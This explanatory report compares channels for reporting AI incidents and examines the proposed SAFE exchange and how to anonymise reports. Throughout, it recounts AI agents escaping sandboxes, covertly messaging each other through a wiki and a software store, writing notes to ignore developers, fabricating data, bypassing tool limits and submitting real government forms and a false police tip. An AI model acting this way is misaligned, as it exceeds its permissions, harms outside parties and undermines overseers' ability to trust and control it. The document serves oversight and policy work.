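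In November the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report AI-powered attacks on them without fear of legal consequences (The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). It then urged federal agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push*, 2026). This would help a power company that an agent had attacked, but it is less clear that it would help the agent's developer. The existing federal law on sharing cyber information was due to expire in December (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026).

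The voluntary channel comes from the key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October. The last three of the ten practices, which deal with reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), developers can tell the three agencies about near misses as well as control incidents. OpenAI could use this channel to report its sandbox escape of May 2026, which was not a reportable incident under any of the state laws.

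Before a developer reports an incident, the agencies want it to have kept logs that an agent cannot tamper with, reconstructed what the agent did and found the root cause. They also recommend that developers provide a channel for outsiders to report problems. Hugging Face could have used one in July to ask OpenAI whether the agents on its servers belonged to it. Developers can also mishandle their own notifications to outsiders. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then, as Fischer and Presta recount, emailed a general public inbox.

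Under the practices, each company sets its own criteria for severity, and the agencies list a common severity score as future work. For now, one developer may rate an incident "serious" that another would rate "moderate". There could be a great many reports. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer. Without an agreed scale, officials would have to read every report to find the few that matter.

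NIST cannot fine anyone, so it is the closest American counterpart to NASA in this field. But a company that uses this channel also sends its report to an intelligence agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency, and it may reasonably wonder who else will read it.

NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621, which examines both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The report provides some of the background for later guidance and does not create another reporting channel. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the planned work, which includes updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. A bank whose chatbot fails because of a fault in another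 company's model still has little guidance on whether it or that company should report the failure.

The government also plans an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Banks, electricity companies and other sectors already have similar centres, where members warn each other of attacks. The AI centre would be the first for a technology instead of a sector. Trump's AI Action Plan called for it in July 2025, but when Cybersecurity Dive reported on its progress, agencies were still circulating a draft memo and Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, could give no timeline. He said the government wanted to get the centre right so that the industry would not feel the need to build a parallel group later.

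In July 2026 the White House announced a coordination group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It is unclear whether this group will replace the planned centre or feed into it. Both are mainly for warnings about cyber threats, a narrower purpose than their names suggest, so an incident in which an agent files false paperwork might fall outside their scope.

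### Exchanges open only to members

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, opened its AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024. More than fifteen organisations, including Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase, helped set it up. It is the existing channel most like anonymised reporting in aviation. An organisation sends in an account of an attack on, or an accident with, an AI system in use. MITRE, which cannot punish anybody and sells no rival product, removes the identifying details and passes the account to a community of vetted members. It considers contributors for membership, so those who share may learn something in return, as banks do in ORX.

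The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. It is therefore better suited to reporting that someone poisoned or tricked a model than to reporting that an agent did something nobody asked for. Only members see the pooled reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many there are or whether they have led to any fixes.

The largest developers have their own arrangement. In March 2025 all the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. It had also tried out smaller exchanges, for example by alerting researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. The six companies in the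 pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, or training data that somebody has poisoned.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or the ability to act autonomously.

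The Frontier Model Forum also limits what a recipient may do with the information. It lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring
- finding vulnerabilities in the recipient's own systems

A company may use a rival's jailbreak to build a test or to train its own model to resist the attack, but not to improve its product in other ways. These limits make it less risky to share information that a competitor could exploit. It is less clear how anyone would detect a breach, because a company's staff can hardly forget what they have read.

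A sandbox escape could probably count as a capability of concern, since that category includes autonomy. Yet the agreement seems to have done little in the cases that came to light in summer 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Forum and all had trouble in tests built by the same contractor, but they seem to have learned of the common fault from the contractor. This may be because the agreement's categories have more to do with what outsiders might do with a model than with what the model might do during a test, and because companies cannot share events they have not noticed.

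Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that in the first year of sharing, members exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, which supported their efforts to make their models safer. The exchange also helped the Forum produce guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. But the Forum gives no count of what members shared and no example of a flaw that one member fixed because of another's warning. Its members fund it and outsiders cannot check the results, so its claims deserve some caution. The Forum has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, since they would help attackers, but it could publish a count without that risk.

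The Forum plans to try the exchange with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. For now, small developers and companies that only use AI cannot take part.

### Public collections

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of real-world harms and near harms caused by AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, which normally links to a published article. Editors check each submission and group all the articles about one event under a single incident number. The database is public and does not remove names, sometimes including the victim's. In September 2026 the newest incident was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. These are serial numbers, so they show only the approximate size of the collection.

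The database captures publicly reported incidents well, as the five at the top of it that month show. In two of them, police officers had used a network of licence-plate cameras to track women they were or had been involved with. In another, police arrested a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour. In the other two, an AI note-taker had added illegal drug use to an Australian patient's medical record, and a man on trial in Switzerland had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on children. Four entries cited press reports, one cited a prosecutor's press release, and none came from a developer.

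The press can report arrests, trials and the accounts of victims who are willing to talk, but it cannot observe a training run. Anthropic's unnoticed intrusion of January 2026 could not have entered any press-based collection until the company found it seven months later. The timing of entries is also unreliable. One of the licence-plate entries relies on a television station's story from 2022, and the knife attack took place in 2024. More entries may mean that AI is causing more harm, or that reporters and editors are paying more attention. Comparing companies by their entries is even riskier, because a developer that publishes its failures gives the press more to write about than one that stays silent.

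The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run a similar collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, since 2023. Software scans news from around the world, groups articles about the same event, and sorts the events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than human editors could read, and it has thousands of entries. But automation also makes the monitor depend even more on what newspapers choose to print, and on whether the software correctly matches articles about the same event.

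In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework to go with it. The framework lists 29 items of information that a report could contain, seven of them mandatory, on matters such as the harm, its severity and the AI system involved. It is a shared format for governments and databases to use, not a place to submit reports, so that somebody could later compare a report filed in Brussels with one filed in Sacramento. It could also help to match two reports of one event, such as the July break-in.

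Public collections help organisations find out what kinds of harm have already affected people and whether an incident like their own has happened before. They are poorly suited to companies reporting their own failures, because the report would name the company and, in most cases, there would be no article to link to.

### What companies publish themselves

A developer can also publish incidents on its own website. OpenAI set up a procedure for this on 16 September 2026, after outsiders had repeatedly disclosed its incidents before it did. Earlier that month, researchers and journalists had revealed that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI conceded its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

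Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company publishes a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, typically those that involve other organisations, take longer, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it has finished. It may also delay the details for security reasons, to meet legal obligations, or to let somebody fix a flaw first. Employees who want to disclose a case and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

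OpenAI published six cases with the procedure. In one, a model it had not yet released wrote notes to itself, for later in the same task, to ignore instructions from developers. The company found 27 such notes. In another, a model looked for leaked passwords to access earnings data, failed to find the data and made up the figures. In a third, agents in supposedly separate training runs left each other messages in an internal software store.

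That last case is the most useful to other developers, because many of them probably have a similar shared store and might not realise that agents could communicate through it. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to look for such channels. OpenAI had no legal obligation to publish the case, and newspapers could not have found it without the company's help.

According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. That is more than most developers have published, but it does not show how many cases employees flagged or how many the reviewers rejected. The procedure is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold a case. The deadlines also do not limit how long a problem can go unnoticed. The earliest of the first six cases dated from October 2025, eleven months before the public heard of it.

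Anthropic's report of 9 October has the same weakness. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, as Hoefer recounts. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications. In July, another model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this about two months later, in late September, and took perhaps two more weeks to tell the police, in early October. The police complained about the delay.

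Curi and colleagues note that Anthropic's report confirmed the Philadelphia case but gave no details of the other government agencies involved. The State Department had already confirmed the visa applications to the same reporters, so the omission did not hide its involvement. When a company publishes a report under its own name, those affected can still come forward even if the report does not name them.

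### The channels compared

The table sets out the main channels as they stood in early December 2026.

| Channel | Who reports | What counts | Who sees it | Names | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers must, anyone may | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | State emergency office | Left out of the annual summary | First summary due from January 2027 |
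| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must | Much the same as in California | State authorities | Untested | In force from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must | Serious incidents | AI Office | Known to the AI Office | OpenAI's report led to an investigation |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers and users of capable agents may | Control incidents and near misses | The three agencies | Company decides what to include | Guidance published in October 2026 |
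| White House task force | All AI companies, by order but without a stated penalty | Any incident involving their models | Task force, those affected and the public | Kept | Anthropic's disclosure; formal process still to come |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Any organisation may | Attacks on and accidents with AI systems in use | Vetted members | Removed | Visible to members only |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member firms may | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Member firms | Confidential within the group | Claims of improvement that outsiders cannot check |
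| AI Incident Database | Anyone may | Harms and near harms, mostly from the press | Everyone | Kept | Incident numbers up to 1697 by September 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers news | Incidents and hazards in the news | Everyone | Kept | Thousands of entries and a common reporting framework |
| Companies' own disclosures | The developer, if it chooses | Whatever the developer selects | Everyone | Developer named, others often not | 19 OpenAI cases by mid-October 2026; Anthropic's October report |

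## Setting up a shared reporting scheme

The ten channels in the table differ because their designers made different choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting schemes in nine American industries, including dams, railways and pesticides, and reduces those choices to seven. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme proposed in August 2026, is a good worked example.

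SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations that Nvidia launched in late July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, and cites NASA's aviation system as an example to follow.

SAFE is still a draft. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments in early September, and there is no public sign that it has started taking reports since. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance in August, and *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) noted that Google was also missing. Nothing public suggests that any of them had joined by early December. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose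 SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* shows that Amazon and Microsoft take part, but the two developers whose accidents prompted the proposal are outside it.

| Design choice | Options in Wei and Heim | SAFE's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Member organisations report to the exchange |
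| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly security incidents involving agents |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Incidents and certain near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or required by law | Voluntary to join, then expected of members |
| Who knows the reporter | Everyone, the receiver only, or nobody | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Analysis, sharing and published advice |

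### Purpose

A reporting scheme can help companies learn from failures or hold them responsible, but Wei and Heim found that few schemes do both, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A voluntary scheme whose operator can fine the people who report will receive few reports, as the FAA discovered in 1975. Wei and Heim suggest separate schemes for separate goals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had proposed something similar in 2024: a compulsory channel, a voluntary one and one for the public, with an independent agency to investigate the worst incidents.

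SAFE's drafters chose to focus on learning, which may mean giving up a benefit of mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that made companies report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful once they had to report incidents. A confidential scheme without penalties probably can't produce that effect, so it has to run alongside the law. SAFE's draft leaves members' existing legal duties in place.

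### Who may report

No single party sees every failure. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed.

People also tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A customer misled by a bank's chatbot will probably call the bank, not the company that trained the model. A scheme that takes reports only from developers would miss the case unless the bank told the developer. SAFE's draft therefore invites companies that deploy models, cloud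 and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as developers.

Open-weight models make this more pressing because anyone can run one on their own machines, where its developer can't see what it does. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. New York's RAISE Act defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would look instead at how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where it is deployed, and they want reports from the whole chain of companies between the developer and the user.

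They also want reporting to be less burdensome, which matters most for small organisations. A dental practice that uses an open model to book appointments has no incident team and is unlikely to work through the 29 items in the OECD's framework. It may not know which authority to contact. American companies already face at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 federal agencies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center offers a simpler approach. It takes many kinds of reports at a single contact point and forwards each to the right agency.

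Wider access also means more reports to sort, and Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints can swamp a scheme. A short form for small deployers, with the technical questions left to their software supplier, might keep the work manageable for both the deployers and the scheme's staff.

### What counts as reportable

Under SAFE's draft, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes it, members would report an incident if an AI system does any of the following:

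- It accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It goes on probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Companies in the scheme would also report certain near misses. Incidents would be reportable regardless of the model's intentions. If an agent attacks a real company because it believes it is taking part in an exercise, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests, the attack would still be reportable. Otherwise, a company could try to avoid reporting an incident by arguing for weeks about what its model believed.

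Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that covered the visa applications, is a useful test of the definition. It sorts the behaviour into four categories. In the first, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which SAFE's draft would cover if the server belonged to somebody else. In the second, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, which the draft would probably cover too. In the third, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages, which would be a near miss at most. In the fourth, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anyone can fill in a public form, so it is hard to call this unauthorised access, and no confidential data leaked. SAFE might therefore have missed these cases, which drew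 the most attention.

The gap arises because SAFE's drafters had security in mind. Wei and Heim distinguish security, which protects an AI system from people, from safety, which protects people from the system. They treat rights violations, such as discrimination, as a third type. The types overlap, and there may be good reasons to separate them, since the details of a security flaw can help attackers while safety lessons need to spread. But a scheme for reporting incidents in which agents misbehave has to cover harm that involves no hacking.

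Designers also have to decide how early in the chain of events the duty to report begins. In Wei and Heim's terms, a test environment wrongly connected to the internet is a hazard. It becomes a situation once a hacking agent runs in it. If the agent attacks a real server, the attack is a near miss if it fails to get in and a harm event if it gets in and does damage. Outside testers will mostly find hazards, and may need a separate channel for reporting them.

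Some companies will look for a way around any reporting threshold. Several US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%, according to Kesari.

### Voluntary or compulsory

By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to the conference version of the same paper, Wei and Heim (2026). Compulsory schemes usually cover serious harm, and they bring in reports. One analysis estimated that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US drug and device regulator's main database because the law requires it.

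Voluntary schemes can reach the smaller events that a law leaves out, but only if companies join. NASA runs a confidential scheme for American railways, modelled on its scheme for pilots, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. Developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share details of their models and have almost no trade unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes.

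Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" to SAFE and that people wanted to share. That may be true of security companies, which already exchange warnings about attackers. Describing your own failure is harder than describing somebody else's attack, and SAFE offers no legal protection to those who report their own failures.

### The dispute over near misses

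Near misses far outnumber accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Near misses provide the most material to learn from, but reporting them also creates the most paperwork. Two organisations disagree about whether the law should require companies to report them.

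GovAI, a think tank, wants them in the law. In September 2026 it made seven recommendations to legislators:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
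6. Try out safe harbours that reward candid, early reports.
7. Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and get the lessons to the rest of the industry.

GovAI's main reason is that existing laws did not make the recent incidents public. The public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and developers that chose to disclose them. The investigations that followed were voluntary and narrow, and left important questions unanswered.

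The Frontier Model Forum wants legal reporting duties to apply only to events that cross a concrete threshold or fall into a defined category of harm. Companies would share near misses voluntarily. The Forum worries that broad duties discourage candour. It also argues that too many reports hide the important ones, that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, and that tight deadlines produce unreliable accounts.

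The worry about volume is well founded, given how many reports English hospitals file and how many sandbox escapes may have happened in summer 2026 alone. But a law could require details of only the most serious near misses, with a periodic count of the rest.

Definitions are a bigger problem. Hoefer reports that the federal guidance of October 2026 describes a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Two companies could honestly disagree about whether the OpenAI agent's failed attempt of 8 May created such a risk. A more concrete trigger would be an agent reaching a network its operator had closed to it, which would exclude the 8 May attempt but include the successful escapes of 26 May. A voluntary exchange needs clear definitions just as much, so the ambiguity is a reason for better drafting more than for leaving near misses out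 of the law.

Reporting in stages mostly deals with the worry about deadlines, because a company can send the basic facts within days and the analysis weeks later. The European code and SAFE's draft both allow this.

The Forum's remaining argument, about candour, is strong against a duty to report near misses without protection, as OpenAI's experience with the AI Office suggests, but weaker against GovAI's full package, which includes a safe harbour. However, GovAI proposes only a trial of the safe harbour, and a legislature could easily adopt the duty without it.

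The Forum's alternative was tested in the Irregular case, where its exchange apparently alerted nobody. Under GovAI's plan, nobody outside a company could tell if it had kept quiet about a near miss, so the duty to report would mean little unless the company had to keep its logs and somebody had the right to inspect them.

The evidence seems to support a legal duty to report a short list of clearly defined near misses, such as escapes from a sandbox, with voluntary sharing for the rest. Such a duty would have forced somebody at OpenAI to decide by early June whether the escapes of 26 May had to be reported. The leaders who missed their significance in July might then have heard about them in time.

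GovAI's call for independent investigations is easier to agree with than to carry out. European law does not require them. In American aviation, the NTSB investigates but has no power to regulate, and companies cooperate partly because it gives them access to the findings. AI has no equivalent body. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office refers to a review of the company's summer incidents by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but that review depends on Anthropic's willingness to cooperate.

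### Who receives the reports

A regulator can compel companies to report and can act on what it learns, but it deters voluntary reports. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want reports that make its own work look bad. A public agency without power to punish, such as NASA in aviation, avoids most of these problems but depends on others to act on the reports.

An industry body has staff who understand the technology, and members may trust it with details they would not give a government. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, designed its information exchange to protect members' trade secrets and stay within antitrust law. However, outsiders cannot verify the results.

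An independent non-profit falls in between. MITRE already plays this role for attacks on AI systems, and the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source software projects, is hosting the SAFE proposal. The draft recommends that no single company or part of the industry control SAFE's findings, and that SAFE's governing body represent interests from across the field. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

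Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects to this arrangement in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once strayed into restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he reported himself to NASA because it was a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest. SAFE's draft includes no such body. Accascina fears that companies near the leading AI markets will decide what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say. He compares this with the internet's naming system, which came under private coordination in 1998 and faced questions about its legitimacy until 2016. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help design the categories and spread the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports.

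The drafters' answer is in effect the promise of neutral governance, and Accascina himself grants that industry moves faster than governments. The earlier examples also suggest that the host need not be public, since American nuclear operators and international banks built effective schemes of their own. But the banks had a direct use for each other's data, and a regulator that could close plants backed the nuclear scheme. SAFE has no comparable means of getting the developers it most needs to take part.

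A reader of the article, Justin Philip Flores, pressed this point. He wrote that pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity, and that controllers can see an aircraft go off course whether or not the pilot reports it. He asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common record where none exists. Such a record would benefit the industry as a whole, but it gives a company with something to hide little reason to join.

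### When a deadline starts

SAFE's draft sets different deadlines for different audiences:

- Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there is a credible exposure of their data.
- They would send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days.
- They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate and subject to security, legal and investigative limits.
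- They would give an update on repairs within 90 days.

How strict a four-business-day deadline is depends on when the count begins. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police shows how much the starting point matters.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. On the night of 18 July 2026, the model came to a police page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it had seen somebody matching the description nearby. The police website flagged the message as spam, and it never reached the investigators.

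Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, it also told them it would publish a report that Friday, which gave them two days' notice before the case became public.

Here is how a deadline of four business days would have worked with three different starting points. The middle row assumes that a careful company would check such logs once a week.

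| Count starts when | Start | Deadline | Notice to police late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 18 July | 23 July | 76 days |
| The company should have known | 25 July | 30 July | 69 days |
| The company finds out | 28 September | 2 October | 5 days |

Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice. A deadline that starts at discovery, as in the American state laws and the European code, affects only the last nine days and gives a company a reason not to look hard for incidents.

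Starting the count at the event would be unfair to a company that had no way of knowing about it. The aviation waiver starts the count when a pilot knew or should have known, and members of Congress raised a similar issue when they asked Anthropic about its hacking incidents. Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. But a "should have known" standard is likely to cause a long argument after every incident. A scheme could avoid most of that argument by starting the count at discovery and separately requiring members to review their logs at fixed intervals.

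The scheme would also have to specify whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting deadline, a question that OpenAI's May escapes would have raised. If the deadline runs only from when senior managers understand an event, a poorly organised company gets more time to report than a well-run one.

### Evidence to keep

Under SAFE's draft, members should preserve several records after an incident, including the prompts (the instructions given to the model), traces of what the agent did, its calls to outside tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. These should let an investigator work out what the agent was asked to do, what it did and what it could reach. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software through which a model uses its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder, because everything the agent does passes through it.

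An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for such a record. Matias and Zhang argue that the way some models are trained gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody can reliably prevent it.

How long a company keeps evidence matters as much as what it keeps. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days and its January intrusion after about seven months. A company that deleted its logs every 30 days would have lost the evidence of both. Long storage is expensive, though. The logs can also contain customers' data and working passwords, so a company should cancel any exposed credentials before putting them in an evidence file.

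A common format would make reports easier to compare. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, sets out the minimum data that an AI incident report should contain. According to NIST slides, it doesn't cover who should run a reporting scheme or which events companies should report, so SAFE could adopt the format but would still have to settle those harder questions itself.

### After a report

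After receiving a report, SAFE would look for control failures that recur across companies. According to the Linux Foundation, reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it runs in, the monitoring, the people in charge and the suppliers. Covering suppliers would have suited the Irregular case, where the common fault lay with a supplier.

SAFE could then publish recommendations, some in a form other companies can use directly, such as tests, detection rules and sample configurations. The draft makes publication subject to safety considerations, and Accascina asks in a CircleID article who would judge them. He proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company concerned could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not have the final say on whether the lesson is published.

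## Removing identities without losing the lesson

Before a scheme like SAFE publishes a lesson, an editor has to remove whatever would show which company it came from. NASA's analysts do this for pilots' reports, and it works partly because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so readers may still be able to work out which one a report came from, even with the names removed.

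### Guessing among six companies

Suppose a scheme has six members and publishes a report from one of them. A reader who guesses at random which member wrote it has a one in six chance of being right. If the report mentions that the agent could make purchases online, and only two members have such an agent, the chance rises to one in two. If it also mentions that a contractor built the test, and only one of those two uses contractors, the reader knows who wrote it.

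Details like these threaten anonymity much less in aviation. If each detail rules out half of the remaining candidates, it takes about 19 details to identify one pilot among half a million, but at most three to identify one company among six.

Rivals also find it easier to work out who wrote a report, because each knows which reports are its own. If only two companies have a shopping agent, the one that didn't write the report knows that the other did. Companies are also rarely equally likely to be the source, and readers will suspect one that runs far more agents than the rest or has already had a similar accident. If five of the six members publicly deny that a report is theirs, they expose the sixth.

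### How an editor prepares a report

An editor can lower these risks in six steps:

1. Store the sender's name and contact details apart from the account, and let as few people as possible see both.
2. Call the sender with questions before editing anything, because the answers may show which details matter.
3. Replace exact dates, product names and quantities with broader ones.
4. Hold the report back until its timing no longer points to one company. Urgent warnings can go straight to whoever has to fix the flaw.
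5. Combine the report with similar cases from other companies, so that the published lesson has several possible sources.
6. Try to identify the company from the finished text, using web searches and a language model, and edit again if that works.

Anthropic published its account of Claude's visa applications under its own name. If it had reported them in confidence instead, an editor might have changed the account like this:

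| Original detail | Published version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The State Department's visa website | A government agency's public website | The lesson applies to any agency |
| Once in May and 19 times in August | Repeatedly, over several months | Exact figures would match other accounts |
| The practice copy of the form failed to load | Unchanged | This is what set the agent off |

The failed practice form has to stay, because other developers need to know that an agent may look for the real website when a copy breaks. But the edited version would probably still fail the sixth step, because the State Department and anyone who had read about the case in the news would recognise it.

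Holding a report back for six months might protect its author, but other developers could repeat the mistake in the meantime.

### Why k-anonymity fails for narratives

Statisticians have a formal test, called k-anonymity, for whether a table hides the identities of the people in it. The test concerns quasi-identifiers, which are details that identify nobody on their own but can identify somebody in combination. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known example, in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k records. An editor can usually achieve this by making the entries vaguer, for instance by replacing a date of birth with the year.

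A table of AI incidents might have columns for the quarter, the kind of system and the kind of event. If three records are labelled "third quarter, coding agent, sandbox escape" and every other combination in the table is at least as common, the table satisfies k-anonymity with k = 3. But all three records might come from the same company, in which case grouping them doesn't hide its identity. A scheme would have to require three companies for each combination instead of three records, and even then a reader could guess the right company one time in three.

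A narrative is harder to protect because it has no fixed columns. Almost any phrase, such as a remark that agents left each other messages in a software store, can act as a quasi-identifier. If an editor made every phrase vague enough to fit three companies, the report would have little content left. Lermen and colleagues point out that researchers designed k-anonymity for structured databases, not for attackers who can read and reason about text. NIST's guide, *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), also warns that some tools that merely mask personal information are not enough for de-identification.

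### What language models can work out from a text

Until recently, identifying the author of an edited text took a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues gave the job to AI agents with web search. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers from their profiles. The agents correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their real names are probably easier to find than people trying to hide.

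Other tests used real interviews that Anthropic had conducted with scientists about their use of AI and had published with some details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li matched six of 24 scientists to their published work. Lermen and colleagues later matched nine of 33. Nobody outside Anthropic could be sure these matches were right.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gets round this by using 822 interviews that a language model wrote from public facts about real people, so the correct answers were known. Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 transcripts in which at least one AI model had already identified the speaker. The table shows how often the models identified the speaker, averaged over 12 set-ups.

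| Treatment of the transcript | Speakers identified |
|---|---|
| Direct identifiers removed | 75.1% |
| Software also masks names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marks as risky removed | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

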